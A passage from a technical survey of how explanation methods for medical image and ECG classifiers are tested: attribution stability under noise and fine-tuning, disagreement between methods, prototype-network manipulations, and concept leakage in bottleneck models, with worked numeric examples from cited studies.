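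z = (c/N) · Σᵢ x(i)

The plain gradient is c/N for every pixel, so its map is uniform. Integrated gradients with a black baseline assign c · x(i)/N to pixel i, so the map is a copy of the X-ray. It highlights the heart and bones because they are bright, and a doctor might think the network had examined the heart. Both maps are faithful, but neither would lead anyone to suspect that the network was using the image's exposure. Sun and colleagues' sensitivity measure would not help either, because the top 10% of pixels can cover only a tenth of such a signal.

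Experiments with diffuse signals fit this analysis. All the attribution methods Adebayo and colleagues tested did poorly at revealing reliance on the blurred background. Clark and colleagues also made whole photographs lighter or darker. Four of their five methods gave more importance to lightness in the lighter images, whether or not the network had learned to use it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues, 2025) objects that most audits examine maps one image at a time and depend on people being able to see the shortcut. It proposes an automated audit based on correlations between attributions instead.

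Signs of disease vary more than planted signals do. A tag looks the same in every image and has a sharp outline, while pneumonia can be faint or widespread and can overlap with normal structures. Many synthetic time series are also easier than real ones, because they mark the class with segments much taller than the rest of the signal. *ShapeX* points out that the informative parts of an ECG, such as the low P-wave before each tall spike, need not stand out. In atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, the P-wave is missing. An attribution that only tracked the signal's height could do well on the synthetic tests and still assign no importance to the flat stretch where the P-wave should be.

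## Measurements of stability

Anyone who can run a model can measure how stable its explanations are, whereas few hospitals could plant a signal in the training data of a model they have bought. The researcher changes one thing, computes the explanation again and compares it with the original, without needing to know which explanation is correct. The result depends partly on how the researcher measures similarity.

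### Measures of similarity

Rank correlation compares the order in which two attributions rank the features. It is 1 for the same order, about 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for opposite ones. Overlap is the proportion of the highest-ranked features or areas in at least one attribution that are in both. SSIM, which the randomisation tests also used, compares the visual structure of two maps.

These measures can disagree about the same pair of explanations. Suppose an attribution ranks six windows of an ECG in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, and after a small change the order is 1, 3, 2, 4, 5, 6. The rank correlation is 0.94, but for a doctor who sees only the top two windows, the overlap is 1/3.

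Comparing explanation maps pixel by pixel can be too strict. If a map's only bright pixel moves one place to the right, the old and new maps have no bright pixel in common. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues therefore average each map over blocks of 3 × 3 pixels before comparing how it distributes importance. Their agreement score for this example is 0.67, where 1 means identical maps. But averaging also makes two maps of unrelated noise look alike, so high agreement is weaker evidence of stability for a noisy method than for a smooth one.

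### Noise, compression and shifts in time

Repetto and colleagues applied ten post-hoc explanation methods to eight networks trained on skin-lesion photographs, children's chest X-rays and retinal scans. They reduced the contrast of the images, compressed them as JPEGs or added speckle noise. The table gives the average structural similarity (SSIM) between the explanation maps before and after each change, for two of the methods and two convolutional networks on the skin images.

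| Network | Method | Lower contrast | JPEG compression | Speckle noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Grad-CAM++ | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| ResNet50 | SmoothGrad | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| ConvNeXt | Grad-CAM++ | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| ConvNeXt | SmoothGrad | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

Grad-CAM++ was more stable than SmoothGrad on ResNet50 but less stable on ConvNeXt. The ranking also depends on the measure. When distance was computed from the differences at every pixel, the ResNet50 maps from before and after JPEG compression were 25.9 apart for Grad-CAM++ and 9.6 apart for SmoothGrad, making SmoothGrad the more stable method. This is probably because Grad-CAM++ highlights larger areas, so there are more differences to add up.

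Some of these maps should have changed, because many of them explain a different prediction from the original. JPEG compression lowered ResNet50's accuracy from 0.91 to 0.77, and speckle noise lowered it to 0.73. Lowering the contrast is a cleaner test because it left ConvNeXt's accuracy at 0.93, yet the network's Grad-CAM maps had an SSIM of only 0.60 with the originals.

SmoothGrad's results on ResNet50 hardly depended on the type of damage, probably because SmoothGrad adds new random noise to the image on every run, so its maps would differ even for an unchanged image. Comparing two runs on an unaltered image would show how much of the instability comes from the method.

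Time series pose a further problem because a signal can shift in time. *CoLaX* (2026), which introduces an explanation method of the same name, reports tests on four datasets, counting only changes that left the model's predicted label the same. The average rank correlation was 0.99 when the researchers added noise or rescaled the signal's height, and 0.96 when they shifted the signal by one to five time steps. The overlap of the top-ranked steps after a shift was only 0.72. This lower overlap may be correct, because if a heartbeat occurs three steps later, a faithful attribution should also move by three steps.

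Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, allowed for such movement. They placed each series at the beginning, middle or end of a longer window filled with random noise, and compared only the parts of the attributions that covered the series. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The table shows the averages for power-demand data.

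| Network | Feature permutation | Feature ablation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (recurrent) | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Temporal convolutional | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Transformer | 0.04 | −0.05 | 0.03 |

Feature permutation shuffles an input's values among recordings, and feature ablation replaces them with a fixed value. A tau of 0.94 means 97% of pairs kept their order, while 0.04 means 52%, which is close to chance. The LSTM's high values are not necessarily a good sign, because Balestra and colleagues also observed that the latest time steps tended to get the most importance. An attribution that ranked later steps higher would have a tau of 1 wherever the series was placed.

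One ECG study measured stability and faithfulness together. In *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations*, networks estimated the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm from drawings of single heartbeats. The stability score is the similarity of attributions after small input changes, and the faithfulness score reflects how far the predicted risk falls when the researchers disturb the highlighted region. These are the median scores for 125 at-risk heartbeats:

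| Method | Stability | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.999 | 0.818 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.999 | 0.003 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.985 | 0.617 |
| Plain gradient | 0.704 | 0.626 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.006 | 0.517 |

Grad-CAM was almost perfectly stable, but its maps contained almost no information about what affected the score, probably because its grid is too coarse to pick out a thin line. Relevance propagation was much less stable but far more faithful. Occlusion may have had an advantage on the faithfulness test, which does something similar to occlusion's own method of covering parts of the image.

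### Two opposite failures

A test that measures only how similar heat maps are can detect the failure in which a map changes although the prediction stays the same. However, it gives a good score to a map that stays the same when the prediction changes, which is also a failure.

Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, looked for both. They trained two networks to detect five findings in the CheXpert X-rays and made subtly altered versions of the test images. The table gives the range of results for seven attribution methods and both networks. The AUC on the original images was 0.88.

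| Failure | AUC on altered images | SSIM between old and new maps |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction changes, map stays | 0.01–0.05 | 0.76–0.88 |
| Prediction stays, map changes | 0.88 | 0.32–0.54 |

An AUC close to 0 means that the networks rated almost every healthy patient as more likely to be sick than almost every sick one. In one example, the predicted probability of atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, fell from 67.1% to 2% while the maps still highlighted similar regions. In the opposite experiment, the maps changed to resemble a square in the top right corner, where there was nothing to diagnose.

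Zhang and colleagues also tested a commercial company's research prototype without access to its internal workings. On altered images, its average AUC on four findings fell by 8.6%, but its heat maps remained similar to those for the original images, with an SSIM above 0.88. A radiologist could not have told from the maps that the predictions had become less reliable.

Two doctors then tried to pick the altered image in each of 270 pairs of X-rays, where guessing would be right about 50% of the time. One, with 15 years of experience in chest imaging, was right in 44.8% of pairs, which is consistent with guessing. The other, with two years, was right in 23.3%, which is much too low to be bad luck. Unless the doctors could leave pairs unanswered, the less experienced one probably saw a difference and mistook the altered image for the original. Zhang and colleagues instead take the results as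 evidence that the changes are hard to spot and that experience may help.

These are worst cases, because the researchers searched for images that would produce the failures. They show that a map and a prediction can change independently, but they don't measure how often this happens with ordinary X-rays.

An attribution map can be faithful even if it stays the same when the prediction changes. In a linear model, the plain gradient is the same for every patient. By contrast, integrated gradients satisfy completeness, which means that the attributions sum to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. If the output falls from 0.67 to 0.02 and the baseline stays the same, the attributions must sum to 0.65 less than before. But rescaling both maps to a maximum of 1 can hide this change.

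### Repeated runs

Sampling error is the easiest source of instability to reduce. When a program estimates Shapley values from random orders of the features, the typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders. Suppose a cloudy patch has a true Shapley value of 0.12 and a scanner label has one of 0.10. If each feature's contribution varies between orders with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the program estimates the two values independently, the standard error of the difference between them is about 0.028 with 100 orders, which is larger than the true difference of 0.02. With 10,000 orders, it falls to about 0.003.

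| Random orders | Typical error of each value | Chance of ranking the label first |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.040 | 36% |
| 100 | 0.020 | 24% |
| 400 | 0.010 | 8% |
| 1,600 | 0.005 | 0.2% |

Sampling four times as many feature orders halves the error. For an image divided into 49 regions, 1,600 orders take about 80,000 evaluations of the network. The errors of Kernel SHAP and LIME shrink at the same rate once the number of samples is large.

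Drawing more samples takes longer but doesn't reduce faithfulness, because it brings the estimate closer to the value that the method defines. Fixing the program's random seed is faster and makes every run identical, but it leaves the error in place. With 100 orders, a program would still rank the label first for about a quarter of patients like this one, and repeating the run would no longer reveal the problem.

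### Further training

Developers of medical networks often start with a network trained on ordinary photographs. They first train only a new final part on medical images, then fine-tune the network by adjusting its deeper layers as well. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, measured how fine-tuning affects heat maps for three networks that sorted chest X-rays into normal images and four kinds of abnormality, including pneumonia and tuberculosis.

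The comparison covers maps from before and after fine-tuning for the 2,430 of 3,354 test images that all three networks classified correctly both times. The table gives the overlap of the highlighted areas, which include every pixel above 20% of a map's maximum.

| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

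InceptionV3 appears to be the most stable network with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 with Grad-CAM++. For COVID-19 images, InceptionV3's overlap was 0.720 with one method and 0.404 with the other. Elangovan and Ting conclude that nobody should call a network's explanations stable without naming the attribution method. They want manufacturers to specify the method when they apply for regulatory approval, and to retest the device if they change the method.

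The result supports this conclusion, although the averages need careful interpretation. Elangovan and Ting gave rare diagnoses more weight, so tuberculosis accounts for more than half of each average, even though it makes up only 4.2% of the test images. Overlap scores also tend to be higher for maps that highlight large areas. Two unrelated maps that each cover 80% of an image would have an expected overlap of about 0.67, close to DenseNet201's results.

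The ranking of models also changes with the measure used. When Elangovan and Ting correlated the maps' values instead of measuring their overlap, ResNet50V2 had the highest average correlation for both methods (0.403 and 0.506), although they describe it as a universal failure because of its low overlap. With LayerCAM, InceptionV3 had the highest overlap but the lowest correlation (0.220).

They recommend DenseNet201 because its overlap was almost the same with both methods. This means the two methods' maps changed by similar amounts during fine-tuning, not that the methods highlighted the same areas. Fine-tuning also raised the networks' AUC from about 0.97 to more than 0.99, so they had learned something new, and faithful maps might have had to change.

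*Agree to Disagree* (2021) attributes a similar instability to the networks themselves. Networks with the same architecture learned different features when they were retrained with other random seeds, data orders or dropout rates (the share of units that training switches off at random). Gradient methods and methods that alter the input both showed this. Support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, did not have the problem. Their standard training objective has a single best solution, so retraining on the same data gives the same model.

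### Disagreement between methods

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists in technology and finance, 22 of whom almost always used more than one explanation method. Of the 25, 21 said they often saw methods disagree about the same prediction. Most compared the top features, their order and their signs, and ignored the size of the scores because different methods use different scales.

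Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods on four datasets. To keep sampling error low, they ran LIME and Kernel SHAP until more samples made little difference, or used far more samples than earlier work recommends. For a network that classified news articles, most pairs of methods gave fewer than 10% of the top 11 words the same rank. For photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored image regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

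On tabular data, the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. This would be expected if the first pair measures sensitivity and the second measures contribution. For example, for the linear model z = 3x₁ + x₂ with an input of (1, 10) and a baseline of (0, 0), the gradient is (3, 1) and the integrated gradients are (3, 10). The two methods rank the features in opposite orders, although both describe the model correctly.

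Users therefore need to know which method answers their question, and few seem to. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for a network that imitated the COMPAS risk score. When the explanations disagreed and one came from Kernel SHAP, participants chose it more than half the time. When asked how they resolved such conflicts in their own work, participants gave an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or no answer in 86% of responses.

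Some researchers try to remove the disagreement. Averaging the two explanations of the linear model gives (3, 5.5), but 5.5 is neither the sensitivity nor the contribution of the second feature. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree, and lets developers control how much they disagree. The explanations then describe a different model, and their agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness because developers trained for it.

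### What smoothing, averaging and robust training cost

SmoothGrad makes explanations more stable by averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input. The function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises until x = 1 and then stays flat. Its slope is 1 at x = 0.9 and 0 at x = 1.1, so a small change in x can make the plain gradient jump. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, SmoothGrad gives 0.54 and 0.46 instead. These are correct averages over the neighbourhood, but each differs from the slope at the input itself by 0.46.

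Experiments on medical images show a similar trade-off. Repetto and colleagues altered skin images to change the explanation but not the prediction. On ResNet50, SmoothGrad's maps had an SSIM of 0.62 with the originals, compared with 0.29 for the plain gradient. Zhang and colleagues changed the predictions instead, and SmoothGrad's maps still hardly changed. On the two networks, the correlation between the size of the change in each prediction and the size of the change in its map was 0.13 and 0.02 for SmoothGrad and 0.21 and 0.25 for the plain gradient. SmoothGrad was more stable partly because it responded less to the model's output.

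An attribution averaged over 25 trained networks may misdescribe each of them, but it can be exact for the 25 combined. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) notes that an averaged attribution is in some cases identical to the attribution of the combined model. This is true of Shapley values if the combined model averages the outputs of its members and the same rule defines "absent" for all of them. A hospital that used the combined model would get a more stable explanation without losing faithfulness, though it would have to run 25 networks for every patient.

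Robust training changes the model so that its output responds less sharply to the input. Let L be the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input, and n the number of features. Lin and colleagues prove that, for exact Shapley values with a fixed baseline or marginal draws,

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ 2√n · L · ‖x − x′‖

where φ(x) is the list of attributions for input x, x′ is here the altered input and ‖ ‖ is ordinary distance. A smaller L therefore guarantees more stable attributions. Conditional draws add a term for how quickly the likely values of the absent features change, which weakens the guarantee. The plain gradient needs a stricter condition, because the model's slope must change slowly as well as its output.

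Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, encourages a smaller L. In Lin and colleagues' experiments on wine quality and handwritten digits, Shapley values became more stable as the penalty grew. This does not make the attributions less faithful, since they are still the Shapley values of the model in use, but it may make the model less accurate. A strong enough penalty would make the model return the same output for every input, so every attribution would be stable at zero.

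The ECG study tried another remedy, changing how the signal was drawn for the network. One version of each drawing was black and white, and the other had colours under part of the trace to show the risk according to a clinical chart. With colour, the AUC rose from 0.719 to 0.903, which is unsurprising because the labels came from the same chart. Guided Backprop's stability rose from 0.800 to 0.985.

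Faithfulness appeared to improve even more with colour, and for every method. But the faithfulness score was much higher for heartbeats that a network detected, and the network using colour detected 85 of the 125 at-risk heartbeats, compared with 23 for the network without it. Among the 20 heartbeats that both networks classified correctly, the explanations with colour were still more stable for most methods but no longer more faithful, and for integrated gradients and the plain gradient they were less faithful.

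## Tests of the explanations built into interpretable models

A built-in explanation consists of values the model used to make its prediction, but people can understand a value only if they know what it stands for. If a programmer accidentally swapped the labels "bone spurs" and "joint narrowing" on the knee arthritis model's screen, the model would still compute the same grades. Each number would still contribute exactly what the screen shows, but the explanation would be false. A network can also learn values that match their labels this poorly without anyone making a mistake.

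### Matches that people cannot see

Prototype networks use pictures to explain their similarity scores. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that this works only if the network scores two patches as similar exactly when a person would find them similar. They tested three ProtoPNets on CUB, a photo dataset of 200 bird species.

In one experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues changed the pixels of a bird photograph by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, too little for a person to notice. Before the change, a prototype of a bird's head matched the head in the photograph. Afterward, it matched the bird's stomach with an even higher similarity, and the network still named the right species. This is a worst case, because the researchers searched for changes that would move the match.

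Their other experiment used JPEG compression instead of an attack. They strongly compressed the images of 100 of the species, as could happen when data come from several sources, and trained the networks on the mixture. On test images of those species, the networks were less accurate without compression than with it, and the similarity to the prototypes was much lower. The networks had therefore learned to use the traces of compression, but their explanations showed one patch of a bird beside another.

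This was in effect a planted-signal experiment, and the built-in explanation did not reveal the signal. Heat maps are also poor at revealing signals that cover the whole image, such as the differences in contrast and noise between the COVID-19 collections. Hoffmann and colleagues expect such flaws to be harder to notice in medical images than in pictures of birds. Training on altered images made the networks more robust but less accurate.

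### The box drawn on the image

The rectangle around a matching patch can also be wrong, because ProtoPNet draws it by enlarging a coarse grid. *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) applies the deletion test to these drawings. The enlarged grid did worse in all cases than both SmoothGrad and PRP, which distributes the similarity score backwards through the layers to the pixels.

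Imprecise boxes can make a network look more biased than it is. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reported that many boxes from the enlarged grid fell on the background, which suggested that the networks were not using the bird. Most of this apparent bias disappeared with SmoothGrad or PRP. The more faithful picture of a prototype match is therefore a post-hoc attribution, with the weaknesses of the method that produced it.

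Another remedy is to change the training. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023) proposes masking the image according to a prototype's similarity map and computing the map again. If the two maps differ, the match depended on pixels outside the highlighted area, and a penalty during training discourages this dependence.

### Birds explained by cars

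In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) replaced the prototypes of trained bird classifiers with parts of car photographs. Their best network still recognised about 85% of the birds, though the smallest lost almost 7 percentage points of accuracy. One explanation matched a bird's eye with a headlight. The classifiers kept working because part of a car photograph can be encoded as a list of numbers close enough to the original prototype.

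They also showed that someone who controls the training of a skin-lesion or bone X-ray model can make a small mark in the image change the diagnosis, while the displayed prototypes hardly change. Both manipulations show that neither high accuracy nor a plausible picture is evidence that the prototypes mean what they seem to. They require access to the model, however, so they do not prove that ordinary prototypes are meaningless.

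### Prototypes missing from the explanation

ProtoPNet may have hundreds of prototypes and display only the few with the highest similarity. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) uses an example of two penguin species to show that the displayed prototypes may not determine the prediction.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity, image 1 | Similarity, image 2 |
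|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

The first image scores 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, and the second scores 137 and 115. If the network displays only the strongest match, it gives both images the explanation "royal beak, 8", although it classifies the second as an emperor penguin.

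Soria and colleagues instead list enough similarities to guarantee the prediction. For the first image, adding the neck patch is enough. Every prototype not listed must then have a similarity of 3 or less, and even in the worst case royal wins by 95 to 81. Their method also uses distances to narrow the possibilities. If a cell is 1 away from one prototype, and that prototype is 5 away from a second, the cell must be between 4 and 6 away from the second.

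This repairs the step from similarities to species but does not show that the fourth prototype stands for a beak. Soria and colleagues added the names only to make the example easier to follow.

### How information leaks through a bottleneck

Concept bottlenecks use words instead of pictures, and training on human labels ties each value to its word. The tie can be loose. Suppose a model gives one patient a probability of effusion (fluid around the lung) of 0.60 and another 0.62. A doctor would read these as the same finding. But suppose joint training has led the image network to add 0.02 whenever the X-ray has a portable-scanner label, and the final layer computes

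z = 200 × (effusion − 0.61)

For the first patient, z is −2, which gives a disease probability of 0.12. For the second, z is 2, which gives a probability of 0.88. The difference comes entirely from the scanner label, even though the final layer receives only the value called "effusion", a problem researchers call leakage.

Concept accuracy does not reveal the problem, because both values count as "effusion present". Correcting the value does not help either, because a doctor who confirms the effusion by changing 0.60 to 1 raises z from −2 to 78. A weight of 200 would look suspicious, but a model with dozens of findings could spread the same information over many small shifts.

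*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy through concepts such as tumour grade, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. Training may lead the model to encode signs of spread in its value for grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also change the hidden information about spread.

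One remedy is to round every value to 0 or 1 before the final step, so that 0.60 and 0.62 both become 1. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes such "hard" bottlenecks as an ad hoc way to limit the information that gets through. But ten rounded findings still have 1,024 possible combinations, which could be enough to encode a diagnosis if the network sets the findings to fit it.

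### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by comparing how much the predicted and true values of a concept reveal about the diagnosis. For concept i, the score is

CTL(i) = max(0, [I(ĉ(i), y) − I(c(i), y)] / H(y))

Here c(i) is the true value, ĉ(i) the predicted one and y the diagnosis. H(y) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis, and I is how much knowing a value reduces it, both in bits.

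Suppose a patient has a disease whenever at least one of two findings is present, and each finding occurs independently in half of patients. The uncertainty about the disease is 0.81 bits, and knowing the true value of one finding removes 0.31 bits. If the predicted value of that finding reveals the disease completely, it removes all 0.81 bits, and the leakage score is (0.81 − 0.31)/0.81 = 0.62. Another score measures leakage between concepts in the same way.

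The scores detect differences that accuracy does not. On one set of synthetic images, two models predicted every concept and every label correctly. When Parisini and colleagues replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model did as well as a classifier trained on the true concepts, while the other was 67 percentage points less accurate. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the CTL score and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. The correlation was lowest for skin lesions, the only medical data, so the score may be a weaker guide in medicine. Giving concept errors more weight in training reduced leakage but never eliminated it in models that passed on unrounded values.

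Such scores are estimates. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, tested a related measure, mainly on synthetic data, and found that its stability depended on the classifier they used to compute it.

A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL score of 0.0523 for an ordinary concept bottleneck and 0.0017 for a design called ECBM. ECBM scores close to zero because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so no information needs to leak through them.

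### Concepts read from the wrong place

A model can also predict a concept correctly for the wrong reason. Margeloiu and colleagues, in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), computed attribution maps for individual concepts in models that classify birds. Maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and no attribution method highlighted the leg for "leg color". *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) likewise reported concepts that seemed to depend on the bird's eye. Occasionally a map fit its concept, such as bill shape, but the model used the same area for other concepts too.

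How people label the data seems to matter. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) trained concept bottlenecks on CheXpert chest X-rays. When every image of a class had the same concept labels, the maps for all the concepts were very similar. The model could recognise the diagnosis first and predict all the findings from it, which reverses the order the bottleneck is supposed to enforce.

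These studies check built-in explanations with post-hoc maps, so their results are only as reliable as the maps. Covering part of the image and then measuring the concept value gives more direct evidence.

### Where the accuracy comes from

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) audited bird models with 112 concepts. They first trained classifiers on the concepts that a human annotator had recorded for each photograph. The best classifier identified the species in only 37.5% of cases, while concept models commonly exceed 70%. The annotations are noisy, so 37.5% is not a strict limit, but the models probably use a good deal of information that the concepts do not express.

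In some models, information that affects the prediction bypasses the values displayed to the user. Concept embedding models (CEMs) represent each concept by a list of numbers but show only a single probability for it. With labels specific to each photograph, a CEM was 67.5% accurate. A linear classifier was 52.2% accurate when given only the displayed probabilities and 68.6% accurate when given the hidden lists. For an ordinary concept bottleneck model, the accuracy gap between the model and a classifier given only the displayed values was about 1 percentage point.

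The rest is in the displayed concept values. Saralajew and colleagues trained models to predict only concepts, then measured how well a linear classifier could recover the species from the concept values. They compared a standard network with BagNets, which score small image patches separately.

| Network | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from concept values |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (whole image) | 95.8% | 72% |
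| BagNet, 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| BagNet, 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| BagNet, 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Much of the species information therefore seems to come from outside the small area where a person would look for the concept. The comparison is inexact because changing the network may affect more than patch size. When Saralajew and colleagues also trained the 33-pixel version to predict the species, species accuracy rose from 43% to 55%, but concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%.

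Even with small patches, concepts did not always respond to the correct part of the photograph. In these models, all photographs of a species had the same concept labels, and concepts about the body, wings and tail often responded most strongly to the head, which is a good clue to the species. Labels specific to each photograph reduced this bias.

In the covering test, Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part of the bird that a concept describes. The CEM's displayed probability for the concept fell by only 0.034 on average, hardly more than when they blurred a random area. Yet blurring changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, and a user looking at the concept values would have seen almost no reason for the change.

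A medical dataset could have the same weakness if its developers labeled the findings based on the diagnosis, for example by marking "cloudy lung" for every patient with pneumonia. A model could then get nearly perfect concept accuracy without detecting each finding.

### Concepts added to a trained network

Labelling findings in thousands of images is expensive, so some developers build a post-hoc concept bottleneck. They keep a trained network fixed, learn a projection from its internal values to named concepts, and train a new classifier on those concepts. They add the concepts after training, as in a post-hoc explanation, but the new classifier computes its prediction from them, as in an interpretable-by-design model. The explanation therefore applies to the new model, not the original.

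*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) replaced the learned projections with random ones. With enough random "concepts", accuracy approached that of the network without a bottleneck. Models with meaningful concept names did only slightly better than random models of the same size.

A small example shows why. Suppose the original network has two internal values, a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 1, and computes its score as 2a₁ − 3a₂ = 3. Two arbitrary mixtures of these values are

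c₁ = a₁ + 2a₂ = 5

c₂ = 2a₁ − a₂ = 5

A new classifier can compute −0.8c₁ + 1.4c₂, which also equals 3 for this input, and match the original on every other input. A developer could name the mixtures "cloudiness" and "heart size". The contributions of −4 and 7 would add up exactly to the score but would be meaningless as explanations.

Schmalwasser and colleagues then used synthetic images of coloured and textured shapes, whose true concepts they knew. They applied two classifiers to the same predicted concepts. One had learned from those predictions, and the other followed the true rule that defines each class, such as "red striped square".

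| How the model learned its concepts | Learned classifier | True rule |
|---|---|---|
| Images from the task itself | 100% | 100% |
| Images that looked very different | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, 25% of labels wrong at random | 100% | 98% |
| Task images, labels from an object detector | 100% | 4% |

Guessing would be right about 3% of the time. The learned classifier made up for the bad concepts by using other information in them, so its accuracy didn't reveal the failure. Random errors in the labels mostly cancelled out, but the detector's errors followed a pattern that the projection learned. The detector had been trained on natural photographs, so simple shapes on a white background were probably an unusually hard test for it.

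If a hospital learned the concept "effusion" from another hospital's X-rays, those images would look different from its own. Schmalwasser and colleagues propose training a simple classifier to tell the two sets of images apart. In their experiments, the more easily the classifier separated the sets, the worse the concepts transferred, with a correlation above 0.9 on the synthetic images. This check requires no concept labels for the hospital's own X-rays.

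### The case for harmless leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against eliminating all leakage. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, it argues, so a model that uses nothing else will often be too inaccurate to be useful. On this view, leakage is benign if the extra information makes up for what the concepts lack and stays separate from the part that changes when someone corrects a concept.

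Espinosa Zarlenga trained a bird model with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed values. Training penalized the model for predicting the wrong species when given the true values of all the named concepts. The model was 73.3% accurate, compared with 47.6% for a bottleneck without leakage, and its concept AUC was almost the same (0.937 and 0.939). Correcting concepts also improved its predictions.

The leaky model seemed to use the concepts in much the same way as the other model. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights in the two models, and on average 4.3 of the five were the same. Without the penalty, the average was only 2.0. But the unnamed values can still affect the score more than the concepts do. If each of the 500 unnamed values adds 0.02 and each of the five concepts adds 1, the unnamed values add 10 in total and the concepts add 5.

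The experiment is good evidence that people can correct a model despite leakage. It does not establish that the concepts explain the prediction, and Espinosa Zarlenga describes them as a partial explanation. The unnamed values could encode a sign of disease missing from the concept list, or a shortcut such as a hospital's metal token, which the article deliberately does not address. If the final layer is linear, a developer could at least show the unnamed values' total contribution next to the concepts, so that a doctor would know how much of the score is unexplained.

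### Contributions that add up exactly

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) avoids an unnamed remainder by using concepts learned by the model. It inserts a sparse autoencoder into a B-cos network. The autoencoder converts the network's internal values into a larger set of concepts, only a few of which are active at each position in the image, and then reconstructs the values from them. The later layers receive only the reconstruction.

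The concepts' contributions therefore add up exactly to the score, and the pixels' contributions add up exactly to each concept's activation. In one example, a concept that seems to represent yellow contributes 4.3% of the score for "school bus". As in other B-cos networks, the weights depend on the input, so these sums don't predict how the score would change without the yellow.

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, prove a limit on the error of such sums when the autoencoder is used only to analyse a network, not to make its predictions. If the step from concepts to output is linear, the typical error is at most the typical reconstruction error multiplied by the maximum change in output per unit of internal change. With a typical reconstruction error of 0.1 and a maximum change of 3, the typical error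 of the sum would be at most 0.3. FaCT has no such error because it predicts from the reconstruction, but this makes it a different model from the network without the autoencoder.

In FaCT, people name a concept by looking at images that activate it. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues check whether a concept responds to similar things in different images by comparing the highlighted areas using features from another neural network, DINOv2. FaCT's concepts were more consistent than those of earlier methods, and participants in a user study found them easier to interpret. A consistent concept can still have the wrong name. If every pneumonia X-ray with a cloudy lung also has a scanner label, people may name a concept after the cloudiness even though it responds to the label.

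### What holds by construction

An interpretable model's architecture guarantees that the prediction can be calculated from the parts of its explanation, provided that the explanation includes all of them. The meaning of those parts depends on the trained model, so it has to be tested for each one.

| Design | Exact by construction | Needs testing |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype network | How all the similarities produce the class scores | What makes two patches similar, and which pixels were responsible |
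| Concept bottleneck | How the concept values produce the prediction | Whether each value measures its named finding and nothing else |
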